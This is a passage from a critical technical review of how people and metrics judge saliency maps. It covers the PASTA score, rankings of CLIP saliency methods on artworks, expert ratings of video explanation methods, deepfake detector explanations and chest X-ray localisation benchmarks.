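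The average of the predicted scores over many images should be more accurate than a single prediction, as long as the errors do not favour one method over another. The scores might therefore be good enough to compare methods even if they are unreliable for single maps. Testing this requires comparing the resulting rankings of methods with rankings by people.

### The comparison with an earlier benchmark

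Kazmierczak and colleagues attempted a check of this kind with an older model, the "human saliency imitator" from *HSI* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). It was trained to predict human attention maps, so that researchers can compare saliency maps with its predictions instead of collecting new data from people. A method's error is the mean absolute error (MAE) between its maps and the predicted human ones.

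| Method | Error against the imitator (lower is better) | PASTA-score on Q1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | **0.442** | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | **3.150** |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

The two rankings, which Kazmierczak and colleagues call consistent, have the top two methods in opposite order. The imitator puts RISE far ahead of Grad-CAM, while the PASTA-score puts Grad-CAM ahead by a negligible 0.04 points. The rankings agree only in placing guided backpropagation last. Two random rankings of three methods would agree at least this well half the time.

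Both columns come from models that imitate human judgement, so even a perfect match would have shown only that their results agree, not that people would rank the methods this way. Kazmierczak and colleagues left the comparison out of the version they published in March 2026.

### Steering a saliency map towards the score

Once a model can predict ratings, one can also use it to produce maps that people should like. RISE is easy to adapt for this purpose, because its map is a weighted average of random masks. Kazmierczak and colleagues replaced the usual weight of a mask, the class probability, with a mixture of that probability and the mask's PASTA-score:

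$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{prob}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary RISE, while at $\lambda = 1$ the classifier influences the map only through the label it predicted. The paper shows the results for two images, with a faithfulness score for each map.

| Image label | $\lambda$ | PASTA-score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
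| Home or hotel | 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| Home or hotel | 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |
| Renaissance | 0 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| Renaissance | 0.7 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| Renaissance | 1 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

At $\lambda = 0.7$ the maps look slightly tidier. At $\lambda = 1$ the map for "home or hotel" marks regions that had nothing to do with the classifier's behaviour and omits others that did, and its faithfulness falls by two thirds. The predicted rating rises by 0.19 points, much less than the score's typical error. The paper reports no human ratings of the steered maps, so it is uncertain whether people would prefer them. An optimiser may raise the predicted rating by exploiting the scoring model's mistakes rather than by finding maps that people like.

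Kazmierczak and colleagues observed that the score favours large maps, which do not always cover the whole region the label refers to. They take this as a sign that comparing maps with object outlines may be an inadequate test. The evidence for this is weak, because neither "home or hotel" nor "Renaissance" names an object with an outline. A bedroom photograph is labelled "home or hotel" because of everything in it. Steering maps for images of dogs or buses would better test whether the score and a localisation metric favour different maps.

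A milder use of the score is to choose among existing maps. For each image, Kazmierczak and colleagues made maps of ResNet50 with 13 methods and kept the one with the highest score. Nearly half of the chosen maps came from FullGrad. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all methods, and they conclude that one can make explanations more appealing without making them less faithful. That seems right on average for this classifier, and choosing is safer than steering because every candidate was at least derived from the classifier.

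But average faithfulness hides the cases where an explanation matters most. With the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, the score would probably choose a map that highlights the animal over one that highlights the snow, and the user would never see the map that could have exposed the fault. If most classifications depend on the object, such choices would barely lower the average.

Kazmierczak and colleagues recommend using the score together with a faithfulness metric. This would have caught the problem with the "home or hotel" map but not the one with the "Renaissance" map, which kept 97% of its faithfulness score at $\lambda = 1$ even though the method that produced it did not use the classifier to assign importance to any pixel.

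## Rankings of saliency maps on artworks

Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, had people rank saliency maps from seven methods for 14 labels in seven artworks. Most of the labels name visible things, such as "snake" or "convex mirror", but one is "lustful". In a separate experiment, Schneider measured how well the same methods localise figures and objects in nearly 2,000 other pictures, so the methods' ranking on a localisation metric can be compared with people's ranking.

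### How a phrase gets a saliency map

All the maps explain versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, and which digital platforms now use to search art collections. CLIP has no fixed set of labels. An image encoder turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers $v(x)$, and a text encoder turns the phrase $p$ into a list $t(p)$ of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two lists measures how well the phrase fits the picture:

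$$s(x,p) = \frac{v(x)\cdot t(p)}{\lVert v(x)\rVert\,\lVert t(p)\rVert}$$

A saliency method can explain this similarity just as it explains a class score. To make a map for "snake", Grad-CAM takes the gradients of $s(x, \text{"snake"})$. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants that combine the gradients and feature maps differently.

ScoreCAM weights the feature maps without gradients. It works much like RISE, but its masks are the network's own feature maps instead of random grids. It stretches each feature map $A^k$ to the size of the picture, multiplies the picture by it, and records how similar the result is to the phrase. These similarities, converted by the softmax function into positive weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, give the map:

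$$M = \sum_k w_k A^k, \qquad w_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\big(s(x\odot A^k_{\text{up}},\,p)\big)$$

In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) timed ScoreCAM at 56 seconds per picture on this version of CLIP, which has 3,072 feature maps. Their method, gScoreCAM, uses only the 300 feature maps with the largest average gradients and took 7 seconds. They found that ScoreCAM tends to produce larger and noisier maps, while gScoreCAM is better at locating small objects.

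CLIP Surgery starts from a simpler idea, which is to compare the phrase with the numbers for each patch of the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that the resulting map tends to highlight the background and leave the object cold. It also contains stray spots, which appear even when the phrase is an empty string. They trace the first problem to CLIP's attention layers, where patches exchange information. These layers compute three versions of each patch, called queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and the match between queries and keys decides which patches influence each other. CLIP Surgery adds a parallel path that matches the values with themselves, so that each patch draws mainly on patches that resemble it:

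$$\sigma(\lambda QK^{\top})V \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \sigma(\lambda VV^{\top})V$$

Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The method removes the stray spots by subtracting whatever the maps for different phrases have in common.

Li and colleagues treat the focus on the background as a defect because it contradicts human perception, and they judge CLIP Surgery, their correction, largely by how well its maps overlap with annotated objects. But CLIP still computes its similarity score along the original path. If CLIP recognised boats partly by the water, CLIP Surgery could hide that. Schneider, too, advises reading these maps as approximations.

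LeGrad, a method for transformers by Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), takes the gradient of the similarity with respect to the attention between patches, discards negative values and averages over all layers. It did better than Grad-CAM on their version of the deletion test. Schneider applied LeGrad to a transformer version of CLIP and the other six methods to a mainly convolutional one, so LeGrad's maps explain a different network from the other methods' maps.

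### Localisation in two collections of paintings

For the localisation experiment, Schneider used two datasets with boxes around figures and motifs in religious art. ArtDL has 3,793 boxes in 808 pictures and 59 labels, including saints and attributes such as an ointment jar. IconArt has 4,931 boxes in 1,037 pictures but only 10 labels. Neither dataset is balanced. In IconArt, "beard", "angel" and "nudity" make up well over half of the boxes, while "Saint Sebastian" accounts for less than 2%.

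To compute the metric, BoxAcc, a box is drawn around the map's largest region above a threshold. BoxAcc is the share of annotated boxes that match this box with an IoU of at least 0.3 or, more strictly, 0.5. Schneider tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 and reported each method's best result. This avoids putting any method at a disadvantage through a badly chosen threshold, but it inflates all the scores. The table gives the percentage of matches and what Schneider reports about people's rankings in the other experiment.

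| Method | ArtDL, IoU ≥ 0.3 | ArtDL, IoU ≥ 0.5 | IconArt, IoU ≥ 0.3 | IconArt, IoU ≥ 0.5 | People's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 52.3 | 30.2 | 28.8 | 14.8 | top three |
| LeGrad | 43.8 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 13.7 | top three |
| gScoreCAM | 38.2 | 17.3 | 23.4 | 11.2 | strong, more variable |
| ScoreCAM | 35.6 | 16.7 | 24.1 | 10.4 | top three |
| Grad-CAM | 26.8 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 3.6 | bottom three |
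| LayerCAM | 24.8 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 6.3 | bottom three |
| Grad-CAM++ | 24.2 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 5.8 | bottom three |

CLIP Surgery came first in every column and LeGrad second, but the order can reverse for individual labels. For "baby Jesus", LeGrad scored 76.8% and CLIP Surgery 48.2%.

Scores were lower on IconArt, partly because 46% of its boxes cover less than 1% of the picture, compared with 19% in ArtDL. Schneider also points to the difficulty of scenes such as the Crucifixion. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because CLIP Surgery did worse on IconArt for small, medium and large objects alike. The meaning of the labels is an unlikely cause, since the most common one is "beard". Repeated objects may matter more. IconArt has about five boxes per picture and only ten labels, so many pictures must contain several beards or angels, and a method that draws one box per map will miss most of them.

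### How people ranked the maps

Schneider recruited 33 participants through the universities of Munich and Göttingen. Their average age was 42, and just over half were students. About 63% described their knowledge of art history as basic, 22% as intermediate, and the rest as advanced or expert.

The artworks ranged from Petrus Christus's *A Goldsmith in his Shop* (1449) to Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* (about 1920), and each came with two labels. For each label, participants used the mouse to mark the regions they considered relevant. They then saw the seven heatmaps in random order and ranked them by how well each reflected those regions.

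CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM had the best average ranks. gScoreCAM also did well but varied more, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM were consistently near the bottom. The paper does not print the average ranks, so the gaps between methods are unknown.

Schneider kept everyone who completed at least four of the 14 rankings and filled in missing ranks statistically. Requiring complete rankings would have excluded 37.93% of participants, according to the paper. That percentage matches 11 out of 29 people but no whole number out of the stated 33, so the rankings may come from fewer people than stated. Even 33 is a small group; another test of maps for text queries had 200 participants.

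People with basic knowledge of art history favoured CLIP Surgery, while those with at least intermediate knowledge slightly preferred LeGrad. The difference was not significant, but the second group had only about a dozen people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no comparison group without knowledge of art history, so it can't show whether art historians judge saliency maps differently from other people.

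### Where the two orders agree

The four methods that people ranked highest also have the four best localisation scores, on both datasets and at both IoU levels. A random ranking of the seven methods would produce this split once in 35 times. That figure overstates the evidence because the bottom three methods are closely related, as are ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM. If each group of related methods counts as one, four methods remain, and a random ranking would put the one with the worst localisation scores last a quarter of the time.

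The clearest difference between the orders is that people ranked ScoreCAM above gScoreCAM, while gScoreCAM had the higher localisation score in three of the four columns. This would fit the studies of photographs, where people liked generous coverage, since ScoreCAM makes larger maps. But the two methods' localisation scores differ by less than three points, and their average ranks may be just as close. The order of the bottom three methods by localisation score varies between columns. Grad-CAM leads them on ArtDL at an IoU of 0.3 but comes last in the other columns.

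Most of the agreement comes from the low scores of the bottom three methods. Schneider takes these scores as a sign that the methods transfer badly to religious imagery, but Chen and colleagues found the same gap on photographs with the same version of CLIP. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM found 20% to 21% of the objects at an IoU of 0.5, and the other three found 9% to 12%. On a set of simpler photographs, Grad-CAM scored 38.9%, below the 52.5% that Chen and colleagues cite for a blob fixed at the centre of the image. Nearly half of Grad-CAM's weights were negative, and its weighted sum, averaged over 4,000 samples, was negative everywhere, which suggests that ReLU often erases much of the map.

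Grad-CAM therefore seems to work badly on CLIP whatever the picture shows. This fits the PASTA ratings, in which people liked its maps much less for CLIP than for ResNet50. A localisation metric can evidently identify methods that fail this badly, and people notice the failure too, but the comparison is much less useful for choosing between CLIP Surgery and LeGrad.

The instructions also favoured agreement with BoxAcc, because participants ranked the maps by overlap with a region, which is what BoxAcc measures. In this case, each participant had drawn the region just before ranking, which probably made them less willing to consider that a map marking something else might be right. They might have chosen differently if asked which map they trusted or found most useful, or if they had ranked the maps before drawing anything.

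Schneider does not report how much the markings and the maps overlap, so the rankings are the only measure of how well they match. Averaging the study's markings for each label would give human attention maps, like those Mohseni and colleagues made for photographs of animals, and all 98 saliency maps could be scored against them. Comparing these scores with the rankings would show whether a localisation metric predicts which map of a picture people rank first. The existing localisation scores and rankings come from different pictures.

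### Visible things and abstract labels

To measure whether participants agreed with one another, Schneider used Kendall's $W$. If $m$ people rank $n$ maps, $R_j$ is the sum of the ranks that map $j$ received, and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{n}(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

$W$ is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if all the maps end up with the same rank total. In a group of this size, it is close to the average rank correlation between pairs of participants.

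Agreement was strong for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* ($W$ = 0.83), the snake in *Adam and Eve* (0.71) and "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (0.62). It was low for "lustful" in Bartholomeus van der Helst's *The Musician*, where no method stood out. Schneider concludes that people agree on concrete, clearly bounded things but diverge on symbolic ones. This is plausible, since artworks express emotions in many ways, which change over history and take expertise to analyse (Padó and Thomas, 2025, *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*).

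But "lustful" is the only one of the 14 labels that doesn't name a thing, a person or a part of the body. The other label that Schneider singles out for low agreement is "Sphinx", which is a visible creature in the painting. "Left foot" is ambiguous, since the picture contains three left feet, belonging to Oedipus, the Sphinx and what may be an earlier victim. Participants still largely agreed on the ranking, probably because most of them noticed only Oedipus's foot.

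A low $W$ also has more than one possible cause, because $W$ measures agreement about the order of the maps, not about the meaning of the label. If all seven maps marked the Sphinx equally well, people would have little reason to prefer one, and their rankings would differ even if everyone had marked the same region. The same would happen if all the maps for "lustful" were equally bad. Comparing participants' markings with one another would distinguish these cases, but Schneider gives only examples of the markings.

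The evidence that abstract labels lower localisation scores is even weaker. Schneider writes that "bridge" and "snake" yielded higher accuracy than "lustful" and "Virgin Mary", but gives no localisation scores for "bridge", "snake" or "lustful". The localisation experiment did include the Virgin, under the label "Mary", and CLIP Surgery found 85.8% of the large figures of her in IconArt, compared with 66.2% of large objects overall.

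Some of the disagreement came from what participants knew. In *A Goldsmith in his Shop*, a red wedding girdle hangs over the ledge, but participants more often marked the belt around the woman's hips. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many also marked the women supporting Christ's head and feet as the Virgin Mary. A map that correctly marked the girdle would have ranked below one that marked the belt. For labels like these, a specialist's box and the markings of people with basic training can favour different maps, and neither shows what CLIP relied on.

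Schneider does draw conclusions about CLIP from some of the maps. For "thief" in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM weakly mark both men crucified beside Christ, while LeGrad marks only the feet of one. Schneider infers that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief, perhaps because crucifixion scenes are rare among its training images. That may be true, but the saliency methods could also have missed a concept that CLIP has, and LeGrad was applied to a different network. Covering the two men and measuring how far the image's similarity to "thief" falls would help decide between these explanations.

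## Expert ratings of saliency maps for video

A clip of someone opening a door contains almost the same frames as a clip of someone closing it, in the opposite order. A saliency map for video scores every pixel of every frame, so it can mark the hand and the door and show which moments mattered, but it cannot show that the network relied on the order of the frames. A network may also ignore movement and recognise swimming from the pool alone. A faithful map would then mark the water in every frame and leave out the swimmer.

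### Localisation in space and time

*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021; not the group behind CLIP Surgery) defines the saliency map of a video clip as an array $M \in [0,1]^{T\times H\times W}$, where $T$ is the number of frames and $H$ and $W$ are their height and width. The paper classes the pointing game as a subjective measure because people draw the boxes, even though a computer calculates the score.

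An annotation can say where something is, when it happens, or both. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use metrics of all three kinds. Let $B_t$ be the annotated region in frame $t$, and let $F$ be the set of annotated frames. The video pointing game takes the highest point of each frame separately:

$$\text{pointing} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{i,j} M_{t,i,j}\in B_t\Big]$$

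For spatiotemporal IoU, the boxes of successive frames form a tube $B$ that runs through the clip. If $K$ is the highest-scoring quarter of all cells in the clip, the metric is $|K\cap B|\,/\,|K\cup B|$. A map loses points for marking the wrong object or for marking the right object at the wrong time.

The purely temporal metrics need only the start and end of a step, such as pulling the cork from a bottle. Let $A$ be the set of frames in the step and $\tau_t$ the relevance of frame $t$, which is essentially its average score. "Peak in step" is the share of clips whose most relevant frame lies in $A$. "Mass in step" is the share of positive relevance that falls within the step:

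$$\text{mass in step} = \frac{\sum_{t\in A}\max(\tau_t,0)}{\sum_{t}\max(\tau_t,0)}$$

Temporal IoU compares the top quarter of the frames with $A$.

Trędowicz and colleagues calculated these scores for several methods on VideoMamba, a network that reads the patches of a video one after another. The spatial annotations are boxes around hands and objects in 300 clips from Something-Something V2, a collection of videos of people handling objects. The temporal annotations are the steps in 300 instructional videos from COIN. READ is their method, and MambaLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of network. The table gives the results for the middle-sized of the three networks they tested.

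| Map | Pointing | Spatiotemporal IoU | Energy share | Peak in step | Mass in step | Temporal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | – | 0.07 | – | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| LayerCAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
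| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

As with photographs, a score means little without a baseline. A map that always marks the centre does as well in the pointing game as integrated gradients and better than LayerCAM. The best method also depends on the metric, since MambaLRP scores highest on pointing and IoU, while READ scores highest on energy share.

The IoU figures make the maps look worse than they are. A random point lands in a box 44% of the time, so the boxes cover about 44% of the picture. A map cut down to a quarter of the cells can therefore reach an IoU of at most about 0.25 / 0.44 = 0.57, even if every cell lies inside the boxes.

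Saliency maps for video also have to identify the relevant frames. About half of the frames in the COIN clips belong to a step, so a random frame is right about half the time. With 300 clips the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so READ's 0.53 is not clearly above chance, although its results on the smaller and larger networks (0.59 and 0.58) are. LayerCAM is far below chance because it ranked the first frame as most relevant in 72% of the clips, and instructional videos seldom start with the procedure. VideoMamba reads each clip forwards and backwards, and on the backward pass it reaches the first frame just before the classifier takes its result. Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for that frame as a bias. A network that reads this way might really rely more on the first frame, but LayerCAM's ranking of frames also did much worse than READ's on a combined insertion and deletion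 test on these videos (0.06 against 0.30).

### Six methods adapted to video

A research group at the University of the Balearic Islands has scored video saliency maps with metrics and also had experts rate them, whereas Trędowicz and colleagues did not ask people about the maps they studied. In *Local Agnostic Video Explanations*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and Manresa-Yee (2024) adapted to video six methods that hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes. They later revised the paper as *REVEX*, which is also the name of their software.

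Each method divides the clip into regions that span several frames, blacks out some of the regions, runs the network on the altered clip and scores each region. The methods differ in the shape of the regions and in how many they black out at once.

| Method | Regions | Visible in each altered clip | Altered clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | about 200 superpixels | a random half | 1,000 |
| Video Kernel SHAP | about 200 superpixels | from very few to nearly all | 1,000 |
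| Video RISE | 196 grid cells with soft edges | a random half | 1,000 |
| Video LOCO | about 200 superpixels | all but one | about 200 |
| Video univariate predictors | about 200 superpixels | only one | about 200 |
| Video occlusion | a block moved through the clip | all but the block | 1,183 |

LOCO ("leave one covariate out") and univariate predictors originally measured how important a variable is across a whole dataset. LOCO required training the model again without each variable. Gaya-Morey and colleagues replaced this with a simple comparison for a single clip. If $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $F$ is the set of all regions, the scores of region $i$ are

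$$\text{LOCO}_i = f(F) - f(F\setminus\{i\}), \qquad \text{UP}_i = f(\{i\}) - f(\varnothing)$$

In the earlier example of the boat and the water, the probability of "boat" was 0.1 with neither visible, 0.2 with only the boat, 0.7 with only the water and 0.9 with both. LOCO gives the boat 0.2 and the water 0.7, while univariate predictors give them 0.1 and 0.6. The Shapley values, 0.15 and 0.65, are halfway between. With two regions, all three methods agree on the order. With 200 regions, the network is run on clips that are about 99.5% black to compute univariate predictors, and its output for such a clip may have little to do with how it classified the original.

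RISE has the coarsest resolution in time. Its grid has seven cells across, seven down and four along the length of the clip, so it cannot separate two events within the same quarter of the clip. It also took more than twice as long as any other method, because calculating the soft edges is slow.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues applied the six methods to one transformer, TimeSformer, and two convolutional networks built on ResNet50, TANet and TPN. They used 30 clips from each of two datasets. Kinetics 400 consists of YouTube videos of 400 kinds of action, often with cuts and a moving camera. EtriActivity3D shows 100 people, half of them over 64, doing 55 everyday activities at home in front of fixed cameras. They made one map for each combination of clip, network and method, 1,080 in total.

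### Metrics for the six methods

The 2024 comparison used insertion, deletion and a related test that finds the smallest mask (the share of pixels hidden) that lowers the network's confidence by a given amount. On average, Video LIME needed the smallest masks, closely followed by RISE and Kernel SHAP. LOCO, occlusion and univariate predictors came fourth, fifth and sixth. LIME also led slightly on insertion.

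In the revised version, Video LIME again led on deletion and insertion, but Video RISE led on average drop. In its usual form, average drop dims each part of the input according to the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A broad map with soft edges leaves more of the clip visible, which may partly explain Video RISE's lead on this metric.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues also calculated localisation metrics on a third dataset, UCF101. No method exceeded 53% in the pointing game, and all IoU scores stayed below 20%. These numbers are hard to interpret for the reasons that apply to VideoMamba. Part of UCF101 comes with boxes around the people performing the actions, so the scores may also be low because the networks recognise a sport by the pitch.

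Deletion is not a safe alternative. Li and colleagues found that different versions of the insertion and deletion tests ranked the same video methods differently, and that on some versions random maps beat real ones. They blame deletion in particular, because removing pixels step by step tends to produce inputs that fool the network. To find out which version to trust, they propose a reliability score:

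$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

Here $\rho_{pq}$ is the rank correlation between the methods' results on clips $p$ and $q$, and $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat a random map on clip $p$. A metric is reliable in this sense if it ranks the methods in the same order on every clip and puts them above chance. A metric can be consistent in this way without being correct. If a metric only rewarded smooth maps, we would learn nothing about the network from it, but it would probably get a high $\alpha$, since some methods always produce smoother maps than others and a random map is the least smooth.

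### What the experts thought reasonable

The 2024 paper also had three experts rate all 1,080 maps. *Exploración de las preferencias de usuarios expertos sobre las regiones de importancia* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) is a larger version of the study, in Spanish, with six raters and the same methods, networks and datasets.

The six raters were volunteers from a university setting, three of them women, aged 24 to 47. All had worked on AI for years and on methods of explaining it for at least two. They took a laptop home and viewed each clip and its label next to the map, without being told which method or network had produced the map. They rated their agreement that the highlighted regions used in the classification seemed reasonable, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The whole set took them three to four hours, or 10 to 13 seconds per map, which may favour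 maps that are quick to understand.

The experts were asked about plausibility, and they had no information about what the network had used. All three networks had classified every clip correctly, so the maps could not reveal any mistakes by the networks. The experts rated one map at a time and never chose between two, although Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe the results as preferences.

Video RISE had the highest average rating by a wide margin. The table lists the average ratings beside the 2024 paper's ranking on the smallest-mask test for deletion.

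| Method | Experts' average rating (−2 to +2) | Rank by rating | Rank on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video RISE | 1.39 | 1 | 2 |
| Video LIME | 0.54 | 2 | 1 |
| Video occlusion | 0.37 | 3 | 5 |
| Video Kernel SHAP | 0.36 | 4 | 3 |
| Video LOCO | −0.09 | 5 | 4 |
| Video univariate predictors | −0.81 | 6 | 6 |

An analysis of variance found significant effects of the method ($F$ = 369), the dataset ($F$ = 163) and the network ($F$ = 12), all with $p$ < 0.001. The method accounted for 21% of the variance in ratings, and the dataset and network together for only 2%. In pairwise comparisons (Tukey's test), every difference between methods was significant except the one between occlusion and Kernel SHAP. Among the networks, only TimeSformer (0.39) and TANet (0.20) differed significantly.

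These tests treat the 6,480 ratings as independent, but the ratings come from only six people and 60 clips, so the p-values are too small. RISE's 0.85-point lead is large enough that this hardly matters for these raters. LIME's 0.17-point lead over occlusion is much less certain.

The three experts in the 2024 paper gave similar ratings. RISE averaged 1.56, LIME about a point less, LOCO close to zero and univariate predictors −0.68. This is only partly a replication, because the same group ran both studies and the three experts may be among the six in the later one. If they are, and the maps were the same, the three new experts must have rated RISE 1.22 and univariate predictors −0.93 on average, so they would have agreed with the first three on the best and worst methods.

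### Why RISE came first

Gaya-Morey and colleagues offer two explanations. RISE put the important regions on the person performing the action, for example in a clip of someone brushing their hair, and its maps are smooth, without hard edges. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because RISE was the only method with soft edges. The researchers suggest a simple test, which is to blur the LIME maps and have people rate them again.

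People who judged saliency maps of photographs tended to prefer maps that covered more of the image. That preference alone probably does not explain why RISE won here, because every map showed only the top 30% of its regions.

Maps of Kinetics 400 clips had an average rating of 0.49, and maps of EtriActivity3D clips 0.10. This difference between the datasets is harder to account for. Gaya-Morey and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of the YouTube videos in Kinetics 400, but if those videos are harder to explain, their maps should have been rated lower. The fixed cameras in EtriActivity3D may film the person as a small part of a room, so a map that shows 30% of the regions would also mark a good deal of furniture.

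### Ratings compared with metrics

Neither paper correlates the ratings with the metrics across methods. The ranks in the table allow a rough calculation. With $d$ as the difference between a method's two ranks and $n = 6$ methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 8}{210} = 0.77$$

That correlation is high but not significant, since with six methods it has to reach about 0.89. It is also sensitive to small changes. Occlusion and Kernel SHAP are only 0.01 points apart in the ratings, and swapping them would raise the correlation to 0.89. Leaving out univariate predictors, which did badly in both the ratings and the deletion test, would lower it to 0.60. The same two methods come top in the ratings and the deletion test, though in a different order, and the same method comes last in both. Gaya-Morey and colleagues noted in 2024 that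 the smoothness people seemed to like brought no advantage on deletion or insertion.

Even this rough comparison is impossible for localisation, because the localisation scores come from UCF101 and the experts rated clips from the other two datasets. EtriActivity3D includes the positions of people's joints, so one could easily draw a box around the person in every frame and score the maps that the experts have already rated. The experts seem to have liked maps that marked the person, so their ratings might well correlate strongly with these scores, whether or not the networks relied on the person.

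There is little evidence on how people judge saliency maps for video. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report finding no earlier work that evaluated or compared explanations of videos from a human perspective. Their results come from six specialists and 60 correctly classified clips. Every method they compared works by hiding regions, so there are no ratings for Grad-CAM or any other method that uses gradients. People without training in AI might judge the maps differently.

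### Explanations of deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector is a network that decides whether someone has manipulated a video, usually by altering a face. Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, propose four metrics for its saliency maps. Three describe how the map looks:

- Smoothness is measured by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A low value means a smooth map.
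- Spatial locality is measured by the spatial covariance of the map, which is large if the important pixels are far apart.
- Sparsity is again the Gini index.

The fourth is a localisation metric, which compares the map with the forged area. Baldassarre and colleagues control where that area is by combining a real video with its fake counterpart so that only one part of the face is forged.

This annotation is much closer to the model's evidence than an object's outline is. The combined video differs from the real one only in the forged part, so if the detector classifies the combined video as fake and the real one as real, the forged part must have caused the change. A faithful map could still mark other areas, because the detector may compare the forged mouth with the untouched skin around it, but a map that missed the forged part entirely would be suspect.

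The three appearance metrics are less well supported as measures of what people want. Baldassarre and colleagues assume that a few highly important regions are more informative than many mildly important ones, but people in the PASTA ratings scored concentrated maps slightly lower. The metrics can also improve while the detector gets worse, as when training a network to have smooth internal activations made its maps smoother and sparser but reduced its accuracy. Hiding random patches of the training videos improved the maps' overlap with the forged area and the detector's performance on a second collection of deepfakes, but had little effect on how the maps looked. A transformer's maps were smoother and sparser than a convolutional network's, and they also located the forged areas well.

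In a small user study, Baldassarre and colleagues compared four ways of displaying a saliency map: applying a simple blur, replacing the map with a single soft spot, showing only the largest blobs of relevance, and adding up the relevance within each part of the face. People preferred the last two, which have the most structure. This is weak evidence against the idea that smoothness alone made RISE popular, since people could have chosen the blurred version but favoured displays with clearer shapes.

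## Saliency maps for medical scans and the judgement of physicians

On a medical scan, the annotated region is usually a lesion or another sign of disease, and outlining it takes medical training. Physicians are also the intended users of the saliency maps, and a map that leads them to accept a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient.

### Chest X-rays and a human benchmark

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods on chest X-rays showing ten conditions, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. They scored the maps against experts' outlines with IoU and the pointing game (which they call the hit rate). A second group of radiologists marked the same X-rays, and the team scored these markings the same way. This human benchmark shows what score is realistic, since two radiologists rarely trace exactly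 the same outline.

Grad-CAM generally localised the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM also localised better when the network was more confident.

The coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps probably explains part of the gap. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell of a 14 × 14 map is 2.5 cm wide. A map that marks only the correct cell would have an IoU of about 0.13 with a round nodule 1 cm across.

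### When a map misses the lesion

A map that misses a lesion may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else, such as the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is at fault. The link they found between the network's confidence and how well Grad-CAM locates lesions doesn't resolve this, because an obvious lesion could make the network more confident and also be easier for Grad-CAM to find.

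A saliency map may miss a lesion because the mapping method is at fault or because the classifier ignores the lesion. If the method is at fault, the hospital can keep the classifier and change the maps. If the classifier ignores the lesion, the map is a useful warning. Covering the lesion and running the classifier again can help distinguish the two, although the missing patch may itself affect the output in odd ways.

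*MedicalPatchNet* removes much of the ambiguity by changing the classifier. Its network labels each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so the map shows what each patch contributed and does not have to be estimated afterwards. If such a map misses the lesion, the error is in the classifier. The network was almost as accurate as a standard one on the ten conditions that Saporta and colleagues had studied. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores an X-ray with the condition above one without it, was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the standard network.

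Some physicians may only want to find the lesion. For them, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, recommends models trained for detection or segmentation instead of saliency maps. A localisation metric is the right test for such models because they are trained to locate lesions.

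### Neurosurgeons' ratings of 16 methods

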